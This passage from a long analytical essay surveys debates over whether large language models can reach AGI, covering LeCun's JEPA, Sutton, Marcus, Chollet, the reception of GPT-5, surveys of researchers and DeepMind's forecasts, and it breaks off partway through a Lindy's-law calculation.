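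LeCun may have come to rely less on the argument that errors accumulate. He listed three limitations of LLMs for Manyika, and that was not among them. He said that nobody can predict everything in the physical world, that LLMs lack a world model to plan with, and that experts can't write training answers for every question people might ask. He added that a "pure LLM" does no search. Some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this very primitive and says such systems are no longer pure LLMs. By that definition, part of his case applies only to the pretraining-only reading. Reinforcement learning also weakens his point about expert answers, though only for questions that a program can check, because the program can mark a million attempts without an expert writing any solutions.

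### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It also learns by prediction, but it predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out the details. Take a video of a hand pushing a cup across a table, with leaves moving outside the window:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current frame x into a list of numbers, s(x). This list is the frame's representation. It might record where the cup is and ignore the leaves.
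2. An encoder does the same for a later frame y and produces s(y).
3. A second network, the predictor, takes s(x) and the action a (here, the push) and guesses what s(y) will be.
4. The training program measures the distance between the guess and the real s(y), and adjusts the networks to reduce it:

loss = ‖predictor(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

The system doesn't have to draw the leaves. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and quantity without tracking individual molecules.

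The system can easily reach zero loss without learning anything. If the encoder produces the same numbers for every frame, the predictor is always right. LeCun calls this collapse and says that preventing it is the main difficulty. One remedy is to add a penalty whenever the representations of different frames are too alike.

Once trained, the predictor can serve as a world model. Given a goal, such as having the cup at the left edge of the table, the system tries out sequences of actions in the predictor, compares each predicted result with the goal, and carries out the sequence whose result comes closest. It can plan this way in situations it has never encountered, whereas LeCun says an LLM needs training for every situation it may face. For longer plans, he wants a hierarchy of such models, in which the higher levels drop more detail and predict further ahead.

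Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using Meta's JEPA model, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before on command, though this kind of planning is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks. The article also finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and suggests that LLMs may reach AGI before any of the alternatives matures. LLMs form abstract representations too, in the layers between input and output, even though their training scores them on tokens. JEPA may well be the better way to learn from video, but that wouldn't establish a limit on what LLMs can do.

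### Sutton's argument from imitation

Sutton objects to how LLMs learn, so his objection would stand even if developers had unlimited text and video. He told Patel in 2025 that LLMs learn from examples of what a person did in some situation, with the implied lesson that they should do the same. An animal, by contrast, learns by acting and seeing what happens. Sutton considers intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks an LLM trained to imitate has no goal in the world. He also thinks it has no ground truth, meaning nothing that determines whether what it said was right.

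A language model that tells someone how to fix a dripping tap has learned what plumbers tend to write about taps. If the tap keeps dripping, the model's weights don't change. A reinforcement learner would have tried a repair, detected that the tap was still dripping, and become less likely to try that repair again.

Patel replied that next-token prediction does have a ground truth, since the model predicts a token and training then corrects it. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. I think Patel is partly right. A lot of text, including weather logs, chess games and program output, records what happened, so a model that learns to predict it learns something about events as well as opinions. But the model didn't choose any of those events and can't run its own experiments.

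Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplies much of what Sutton said was missing. The model has a goal, it makes its own attempts, and the result of the check doesn't depend on what any person would have said. When Patel raised the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics differs from learning about the physical world, because it only requires working out the consequences of assumptions, while a learner has to discover how the world behaves.

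Sutton made the point more precisely in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed is his former student and the co-founder of their company, Oak Lab. A system can plan in chess or mathematics without learning how its world works, because the rules of chess fix what each move does and the proof checker Lean determines exactly where each step of a proof leads. Sutton said that no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is a fairly well-known one, since it learned its own model of chess, Go and Atari games and used it to plan. Javed's claim is narrower and easier to defend. He said that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself.

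Coding falls somewhere between proving theorems and acting in the physical world. An agent that runs an unfamiliar program to see what it does learns from the consequences, which the people who wrote the program may not be able to predict either. So "no goal and no ground truth" no longer describes coding agents well.

Sutton and Javed have two objections left. The first is that people still have to build the training environments. Javed asks who would generate the synthetic data if the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic all went on holiday. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. It could in principle learn from its own flights, but otherwise it would have to wait for experts to work out what data it needs. The second is that Sutton thinks the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that nobody can prepare a system for all of it in advance.

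They also object that models stop learning once a company releases them. "Their weights never change," Sutton said. Javed conceded that this isn't true of every product, since the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model with batches of data from many users. He wants a model that one person can teach. Simply training on that person's examples one at a time doesn't work, because each update damages what the network already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton said it is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most hardly change, and continually add and test new units with random weights.

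When the interviewer asked whether LLMs could use these methods, Javed said yes, as long as developers trained a new model with them from the start. This is a large concession, because it suggests that the missing piece, in Sutton and Javed's view, could be a new way of training a large network. People would then disagree about whether the result was still an LLM. Sutton estimates that the fluent use of language makes up 20% to 25% of intelligence, but doesn't explain how he got the number. Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. Patel asked what makes humans special, since no animal can make semiconductors or go to the Moon. Sutton answered that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

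### Marcus's argument for symbols

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on inputs that resemble their training examples but are unreliable on inputs that differ greatly from them. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. A person who saw the examples would guess that the output always matches the input. The network failed on odd numbers because it had only seen a 0 in the last place. A symbolic program with a variable x and the rule "output x" would work for any number.

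Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, make a related argument about today's models, that the right output doesn't prove the right process. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they hadn't seen before, though nobody would credit the pigeons with abstract reasoning on that basis. In another study, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

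The argument needs cases in which the difference in process leads to mistakes, because a different process isn't necessarily worse. The overconfident ratings are one example. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate when testers removed key information, which suggests that the models had been relying on something else. The same models became unstable after small changes to the questions. These are signs that particular models are brittle, but they don't show whether more training would fix that.

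Marcus thinks the solution is to combine neural networks with symbols. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, says it is "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and use symbolic world models. He was referring to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. As Astra played the benchmark's unfamiliar games, it invented a compact notation for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When it could also run code, it wrote its own tools. For one maze game, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

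This seems to support Marcus, since programs and proof checkers are symbolic in his sense. A sorting function works on any list, of any length, and a model that calls the function gets that reliability without having to learn it. Such systems make it hard to argue that symbols are unnecessary for general intelligence.

But people who believe in scaling can point out that nobody built a symbolic module into Astra's games. The network wrote the notation and the tools itself, which it had learned to do from training. Marcus has argued for hybrid systems for years because he didn't think networks alone would be enough. Astra supports his view that intelligent systems need symbols, but it counts against the idea that engineers have to put them there. A code interpreter belongs to the harness, so a success that depends on one counts as the work of an "LLM alone" only under the whole-system reading.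 The notation in the standard test was ordinary model output, so it also counts under the trained-model reading, although the harness carried the notes forward.

Marcus calls his comments very tentative and says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to do best on tasks where a program can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also cites a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 about ten tasks that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed.

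Some independent evidence supports hybrids. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a puzzle solver they built without a neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains the examples, costs $0.000035 per task, and solves 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They report that combining it with a neural solver works better than using either alone, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

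### Chollet's argument from efficiency

Chollet doesn't claim that LLMs lack skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is what intelligence produces, and that a developer can also produce it by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out the technical weights, his measure has roughly this form:

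intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalising is harder when the task is less like anything the system has seen before. Suppose two programs each learn to win 90% of their games at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the one that needed 20 games is far more intelligent by this measure.

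If intelligence is measured as skill relative to experience, a bigger training run can make a model better at everything without making it more intelligent, because the run adds experience as well as skill.

Some people don't accept the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our loose everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. A practical objection is that an employer who wants a contract drafted doesn't care how many contracts the model has read. The amount of training doesn't matter under OpenAI's economic definition either. Efficiency matters most when a job is so new, or so particular to one company, that there is little to train on.

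Chollet's public comments have changed as the models improved. In 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark again in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In January 2025 Chollet wrote that a system that passes the first ARC-AGI test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems that it can't have memorised. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this comment on his blog. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

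François Chollet said in a March 2026 interview that scaling is producing real progress but is unlikely to be the best route, according to Summify's summary, *François Chollet*. He credits the success of coding agents to rewards that a program can verify, not necessarily to greater fluid intelligence. He still expects AGI by about 2030, and thinks it may be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge. The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, and Chollet said a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

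The rapid rise came within six months. In its September analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

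Astra learns new games efficiently by the benchmark's measure, but ARC Prize counts only the actions taken inside each game. It leaves out what Astra absorbed in training, which counts against the system under the 2019 definition. So one could accept the result in full and still say that Astra isn't very intelligent in Chollet's original sense. However, nobody knows how to measure the denominator of his formula for a model like Astra, or for a person, whose priors come from evolution. I think the result is real evidence that LLMs can adapt quickly to something new, but it doesn't show that they acquired this ability efficiently.

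### Where the four disagree

None of the four thinks larger LLMs are enough, but they propose very different replacements and disagree most about whether deep learning is the right foundation. LeCun thinks it is. He objects mainly to what LLMs predict, and JEPA, like LLMs, consists of neural networks that learn by gradient descent, a method of making many small adjustments. Sutton also keeps neural networks but has less confidence in how they learn. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he told Patel. He thinks it finds some solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in the algorithm favours a solution that also works on new problems, so he plans to change the algorithm.

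Marcus wants to keep the networks and add symbols. Chollet's position is the most radical. His laboratory, Ndea, aims to replace the fitted network with the shortest program that explains the data, found by a method he calls "symbolic descent". For the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, the program "double n" would also give the correct millionth term, while a curve fitted to the four points might be wrong beyond them. According to Summify's summary, the chance of success is about 10–15%.

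Sutton's bitter lesson is awkward for Marcus. Sutton says that general methods have "totally won", and he regards LLMs as a breakthrough in language, where symbolic methods had held out. Chollet can claim to follow the lesson, because he wants a computer to search for the symbols instead of having experts write them, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

LeCun and Sutton both want a system that learns a world model and plans with it, but they disagree about where most of the learning comes from. LeCun thinks it comes mainly from observation, and in 2016 he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. Sutton considers acting and receiving rewards the basis of intelligence.

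LeCun also disagrees with Marcus about how a mind should represent its plans. He told Manyika that search should take place in a continuous space of abstract representations, not in tokens or language. Astra did much of its visible planning on ARC-AGI-3 in a written notation made of tokens, which Marcus welcomed as a vindication. If planning in this kind of notation keeps working on problems less well defined than puzzles, that will be evidence against LeCun's view.

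## The case that the field has moved from breakthroughs to products

While LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Chollet object to the method, Yannic Kilcher's argument is mostly about what companies are doing with it. In one week of August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss, its first open models since 2019. Kilcher concluded that the big advances were over and that companies were now refining a product.

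Kilcher led the development of OpenAssistant, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT. He has a PhD from ETH Zurich and is chief technology officer of DeepJudge, which makes software for processing legal documents, according to The Gradient. He had more than 230,000 YouTube subscribers, according to *SDS 733*, a Super Data Science podcast episode about OpenAssistant.

His GPT-5 video started a long argument on the forum Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces. The moderator chose a representative sentence from the video as the headline, "The era of boundary-breaking advancements is over", and added a question mark. An earlier headline had mentioned AGI, which derailed the discussion. A summary on a news aggregator gives Kilcher's argument in roughly these steps:

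1. OpenAI trained the new models with synthetic data (text that other models generate) and reinforcement learning, both aimed at uses it had chosen.
2. This made the models very good at using tools, at the cost of broad knowledge.
3. OpenAI set low prices for GPT-5: $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output.
4. Scaling could continue for another two or three orders of magnitude, but the gains wouldn't be worth the cost.
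5. The field has therefore entered its Samsung Galaxy era, in which each new model, like each new phone, is a small upgrade on the last.

The first three steps fit together well. A model that can search the web doesn't need to store as many facts in its weights, so its developer can make it smaller and cheaper to run. At GPT-5's prices, a coding job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs 45 cents.

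But the first step is partly a guess, because OpenAI disclosed very little about GPT-5's training. *GPT-5's Rough Takeoff*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports only that the data included web content, licensed data, and human and generated input, and that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the models to reason. Others did notice the same tendency. According to *Special RL is all you need?*, a Smol AI digest of posts from that month, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy complained that LLMs were becoming "a little too agentic" because developers were chasing benchmarks made of long tasks.

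The second step looks doubtful for GPT-5. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, one point more than GPT-4. They didn't score gpt-oss, so Kilcher may have been right about that model. But a small model like gpt-oss might know less because of its size, rather than because its developer trained it to use tools.

The fourth step is a judgement about money. If a training run costs $100 million, a run with 100 times the compute would cost $10 billion, and one with 1,000 times the compute would cost $100 billion, unless computing got cheaper. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the hundredfold increase would roughly halve the reducible loss. Whether that is worth $10 billion depends on what customers will pay for the better model, so the answer could change without any new discovery about neural networks.

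The phone comparison has its own problems. One reader on Hacker News pointed out that by the time of the Galaxy, manufacturers were making a profit on every phone, and asked whether any of the big LLMs were profitable. Modest releases could also add up to a large improvement, since ten successive gains of 10% make something 2.6 times as good.

### Newport and Evans

*What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, computer scientist Cal Newport's summary of his New Yorker essay, gives a similar account with more of the technical history. He attributes the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenAI's pretraining of larger networks on more text. After GPT-4, companies kept scaling but got less for it. Around autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which brought narrower gains on specific kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car, with GPT-3 as a sedan and GPT-4 as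 a sports car, and post-training to souping up a car that already exists.

In a radio interview on NSPR (2025), Newport said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had landed right on Kaplan's 2020 curve, and that progress "fell off that curve" some time after GPT-4. But the curve predicts only loss, so showing that later models had left it would require their loss figures, which companies rarely publish. Newport's better evidence is about usefulness, though it is one critic's impression. Marcus told him that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than the 2024 ones, despite the higher benchmark scores.

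The car metaphor also assumes that post-training can only improve what is already there. Pretraining and reinforcement learning change the same weights, and there is no obvious reason reinforcement learning should always have the smaller effect. Newport therefore needs evidence that the gains from post-training were narrow.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, also found GPT-5 interesting as "a step towards product", but he didn't claim that progress had slowed. In his newsletter of 10 August, he wrote that GPT-5 continued the steady improvement of LLMs since 2022 and put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks, but wasn't a step change. He thinks an LLM is a raw technology that looks like a finished product because anyone can type a question into it. Databases were once raw technology too, and there are now thousands of database products, because people work better with software designed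 around their task. Evans expects LLMs to become mostly features inside other companies' products.

### The router

The step Evans had in mind was the router. Until then, ChatGPT users had to choose from a menu of models with names like 4o and o3, and few could have known which was best for a given question. Evans called the menu absurd and cited an old rule of interface design, that a computer shouldn't ask a question if it should be able to work out the answer.

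GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a family of models with a router that sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasoned before answering. The router chose based on the type of request, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". It also learned from how people used it. A question about the capital of Australia would go to the fast model, while a request for an exam timetable with no clashes would ideally go to the reasoning model. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both.

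A router can save a great deal of money. Suppose a reasoned answer takes 20 times as much computation as a fast one, and one question in ten needs it. Reasoning about everything would cost 20 units per question. A perfect router would bring the average down to 2.9:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

GPT-5's router, which picks the model that answers each question, looked like a product decision because it doesn't make the best model any better. If it misjudges a hard question, the user gets a worse answer than the system could have given. The router was broken at launch, so many people formed their opinion of GPT-5 from the wrong model.

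The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* called the router the main technical innovation in GPT-5 and suggested that it "may well be an admission" that LLMs couldn't improve much further towards AGI. The article noted that GPT-5 scored 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, slightly below the 44% reported for xAI's Grok 4. It also speculated that the new reasoning model might just be existing models prompted repeatedly until they did better.

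The article's historical comparison is more useful than its speculation. In the 1990s, AI researchers worked on "meta-reasoning", or reasoning about how much reasoning to do. A program planning a route across a complex map might have to examine another hundred alternatives to shorten its best route by 5%, and at each point it should estimate whether the improvement justifies the extra computation. The router makes a crude version of this decision, which is useful whether or not the underlying models are close to their limit. A company with hundreds of millions of users would want to save computation on easy questions even if it expected to build AGI the following year.

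### The replies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the fullest reply, *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. He concedes that OpenAI botched the launch and overhyped the model, and that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4o and o3 than GPT-4 did on GPT-3. The title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a good model called r1 and, in his view, everybody overreacted. He thinks people made the opposite mistake with GPT-5.

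He argues partly that the name GPT-5 led people to make the wrong comparison. They expected one leap from GPT-4, but OpenAI had already delivered much of the improvement through GPT-4o, o1 and o3. One person he quotes says that o3 should have been called GPT-5. Another, Peter Gostev, tried to compare the oldest GPT-4 he could still get with current models and struggled to find any interesting task the old model could do.

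This is a good answer to anyone who thought nothing had happened since GPT-4, and Hendrycks and colleagues' scores of 27 and 57 support it. But two data points can't show whether progress had recently slowed, which was the question. Zvi also reproduces a chart of scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The person who posted it thought OpenAI seemed to be slowing down, while Anthropic had made very steady progress and Google had had a breakthrough with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, GPT-5 was a poor guide to the field as a whole.

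Zvi's second point is that GPT-5 wasn't much of a test of scaling, because OpenAI hadn't scaled it up as people assumed. *notes and updates on gpt 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says pretraining compute grew roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI thought GPT-5 wasn't a major scale-up even over GPT-4.5. The post calls GPT-5 "more of a product release" but adds that this doesn't mean progress has stalled.

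Kilcher could reply that this was his point, since OpenAI would have built a bigger model if one had been worth the money. Sam Altman, whom Zvi quotes, said the company was short of chips. He said it could have made another giant model but would have had to disappoint the many people who wanted to use it, so it tried to keep inference costs down instead. That explanation fits both views, and GPT-5 alone couldn't show whether the chip shortage or poor returns on scaling mattered more. Building more data centres would end the shortage but wouldn't improve the returns.

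There was also disagreement about who should be able to notice progress. Altman had said that chatbots were "not going to get much better", but also that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Zvi takes the first remark to be about casual conversation. Once a model reliably gives a good answer to a simple question, a more intelligent model can't do much better. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related point, that progress looks slow to people who compare one fast, cheap model with the next and quicker to people who compare the expensive reasoning models. Disappointment among ordinary ChatGPT users is therefore weak evidence about the most capable systems. (More than 4,000 of them signed a petition to get GPT-4o back, and Zvi thinks they missed its flattery.)

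Zvi is most impatient with the idea that selling products means giving up on AGI. Kapoor told the Financial Times that AI companies were "slowly coming to terms with the fact that they are building infrastructure for products". Zvi answers that OpenAI is both a research laboratory and a consumer company, and asks why profitable AI should make AGI less likely. That doesn't fully answer Charles, a commenter he quotes, who thought that a company expecting AGI within five years wouldn't put so much effort into consumer products, though such a company might still want the revenue to pay for research.

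Some people accepted that the focus had shifted to tools and products but saw this as progress. The day after the launch, the investor Tunguz wrote in *gpt5 tool calling revolution* that GPT-5 was revolutionary for its ability to act, by choosing a model and calling tools, rather than for the amount of knowledge it had. He and Kilcher saw the same change in the models but disagreed about whether it was a breakthrough.

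A Hacker News reader also pointed out that in the same week Google had announced Genie 3, which generates 3D worlds in real time as the user moves through them. Genie 3 is an apparent counterexample to the claim that the whole field has run out of breakthroughs. Commenting on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), a follow-up from September, Thane Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable" but said he was surer than ever that LLMs wouldn't scale to AGI.

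### Four predictions

First impressions of a model are poor evidence for or against the argument. Wiblin recounts that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later. A better test is whether the argument's predictions come true. Evans's version requires only the last of these four predictions to hold, Newport's requires the first two, and Kilcher's requires all four.

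1. Gains get smaller. The fair measure is the gain per year. If models improve by 12 points a year on some test, a company that releases one every two years gains 24 points each time, and one that releases every two months gains 2. Public releases may also understate progress, because, as Zvi notes, a company with an exceptional coding model has reasons not to hand it to competitors.

2. Gains stay within the tasks that developers trained for. Scores in mathematics and code would keep rising while scores on unfamiliar kinds of problem stayed flat. Similar gains on both would count against Newport. Companies don't publish full lists of their training tasks, so the best tests are ones that outsiders write after a model is finished and keep private.

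3. No new paradigm appears. If a "standard breakthrough" in Khoja and Hiscott's sense is enough, the first reasoning models were less than a year old when Kilcher made his video. If only a paradigm shift counts, the transformer dates from 2017, and a few years without another would prove very little.

4. Effort moves from research to products. A growing product business isn't enough to confirm this. If a laboratory with 100 researchers and 100 product staff grows to 200 researchers and 300 product staff, the product share rises from 50% to 60% while the research team doubles. Kilcher's claim would need research to shrink, or at least to turn from new methods to refining old ones.

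## The view that LLMs need a few further breakthroughs

Many people in the field, including some who helped build the leading laboratories, think LLMs will be part of AGI but still need one or more new ideas. They would add these to present systems, whereas LeCun or Chollet would start again on a different foundation. The timing depends largely on how big the missing ideas are. An advance the size of the first reasoning models might come within a couple of years, but one as big as the transformer could take much longer.

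### What they think is missing

In an April 2026 interview with Y Combinator, the start-up investor, Hassabis named continual learning (lasting learning from experience after a model's release), memory, reasoning and consistency as remaining gaps, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A new idea seems most necessary for continual learning, which a model with fixed weights doesn't do at all. Models already have reasoning and consistency to some extent, and both have improved with ordinary training, so more of the same training might be enough for them.

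Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling because spending on data and compute reliably produced a better model, whereas spending on research might produce nothing. But the supply of data is finite, and Sutskever doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

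Sutskever considers the most fundamental problem to be that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". For example, a coding model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also does very well but has practised for only 100 hours. He also suspects that developers choose their reinforcement-learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well but have had less economic effect than their scores suggest.

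One reply is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but argues that people must have a better way of learning because they pick up algebra and coding quickly and reliably, though their distant ancestors did neither. The argument is suggestive, but programmers also use an inherited capacity for language and planning, so evolution may be helping there too.

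Sutskever says he has opinions about what this better way of learning is but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge them. He did talk about value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, while a model in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it gets any score. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks developers could get the same results without them, more slowly.

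He also objects to the usual idea of AGI as a finished mind that can do every job. By that standard, he says, humans aren't AGIs, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could be sent to learn programming or medicine. Such a system's main function would be continual learning, so a model that starts with a great deal of knowledge but never learns again would not meet his goal.

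Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder who complained that models were too agentic, told Patel in another interview, in October 2025, that AGI was still about a decade away. He has since changed his mind about agents, so he may no longer hold that estimate.

### What Altman said about a new architecture

People sometimes count Sam Altman in this group because of one sentence. On 14 February 2026 he spoke at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, where somebody asked which area of AI was as underrated as OpenAI had been in 2016. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes the answer. Altman bet that there was "another new architecture to find", and that it would improve on the transformer by as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs. (LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, were a leading design for language models before the transformer.)

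Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took Altman's prediction that a better architecture exists as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. But the prediction could be true even if transformers would get to AGI, since a new design might do the same work with far less compute. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that in the same talk he told second-year students they would graduate into a world with AGI. They would graduate around the middle of 2028, which leaves little time to find a new architecture and build a product on it.

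Altman was blunter in a later talk at Stanford, saying that betting against LLM scaling "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. But he admitted that LLMs "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that take a lot of judgement. In December 2025, The Independent reported, he had predicted that the next big breakthrough would come when AI systems gained "infinite, perfect memory". He therefore shares some of Hassabis's worries about what models lack, but still backs scaling.

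### What surveys of researchers show

The best-known evidence of researchers' views is the March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites this as a sign that many researchers don't expect AGI to emerge from predicting the next word. But the wording covers all current approaches, not just LLMs. Somebody who expected AGI to be an LLM with a new kind of memory could have answered "unlikely", and so could Marcus. The 76% therefore includes both people who want to add to LLMs and people who want to replace them, and the figure doesn't show how many there are of each.

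The sample was also less expert than the headline suggests. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students (AAAI, 2025). Some 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). If the AGI questions attracted a share in that range, the 76% describes the views of roughly 150 to 260 people. Random error on a sample that size is only five to seven percentage points, so 76% would still be a clear majority. It would matter more if people with strong doubts about AGI were more likely to answer.

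Many respondents to the questions on reasoning wanted something like Marcus's solution. About 62% thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study and works at IBM, has suggested that a language model could propose an answer and a symbolic component could check whether it makes logical sense. She told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that some models could solve gold-medal Olympiad problems but still fail at simple arithmetic.

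All this predates the coding agents of 2026. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer survey on when AGI would arrive, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It didn't settle whether scaling would be enough. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required beating a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

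### The forecasts from DeepMind

Hassabis and Legg expect AGI much sooner, and both moved their forecasts in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in 5 to 10 years |
| Around May 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in 2030, give or take a year |
| September 2026 | Legg | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in 2 to 3 years |
| November 2026 | Legg | 65% chance of AGI by 2028 |

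"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in October. Tom's Guide attributes this partly to progress in agents that can carry out long tasks with tools. It doesn't mention any new way to make models keep learning, which he listed in April as a missing piece. Hassabis has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously, so his dates may not be pure predictions.

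If Hassabis still uses the definition of AGI he gave at Davos in January, he is forecasting a machine that can do work like Einstein's by 2028 or 2029. Legg expects "full AGI", his closest equivalent, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder. Either the two DeepMind co-founders disagree by several years, or Hassabis has lowered his bar for AGI without saying so.

Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 had hardly moved for 15 years. He first published it on his blog in late 2011 and repeated it in 2023, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. In September 2026 he still called himself "comfortable" with it and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. But the same forecast implies a higher annual chance of AGI as the time left shrinks. If "by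 2028" means by the end of that year, a 50% chance works out at about 4% a year in 2011 and about 26% a year in September 2026. The rise to 65% in November takes the annual figure to about 40%.

Inc. Russia reports that Legg raised his forecast during a series of scientific results produced with AI, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Inc. Russia doesn't quote him saying that these results changed his mind. If they did, he was responding to what current models could already do, since nobody had announced that the missing breakthroughs had been made.

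### How long a missing idea might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against those who conclude that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last.

Let a be the present age of an idea and T the total time between its discovery and the next advance of the same size. If nothing is special about the present moment, it could fall anywhere in that stretch, so a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than t when T is greater than a + t, which is the same as a/T being less than a/(a + t). That gives:

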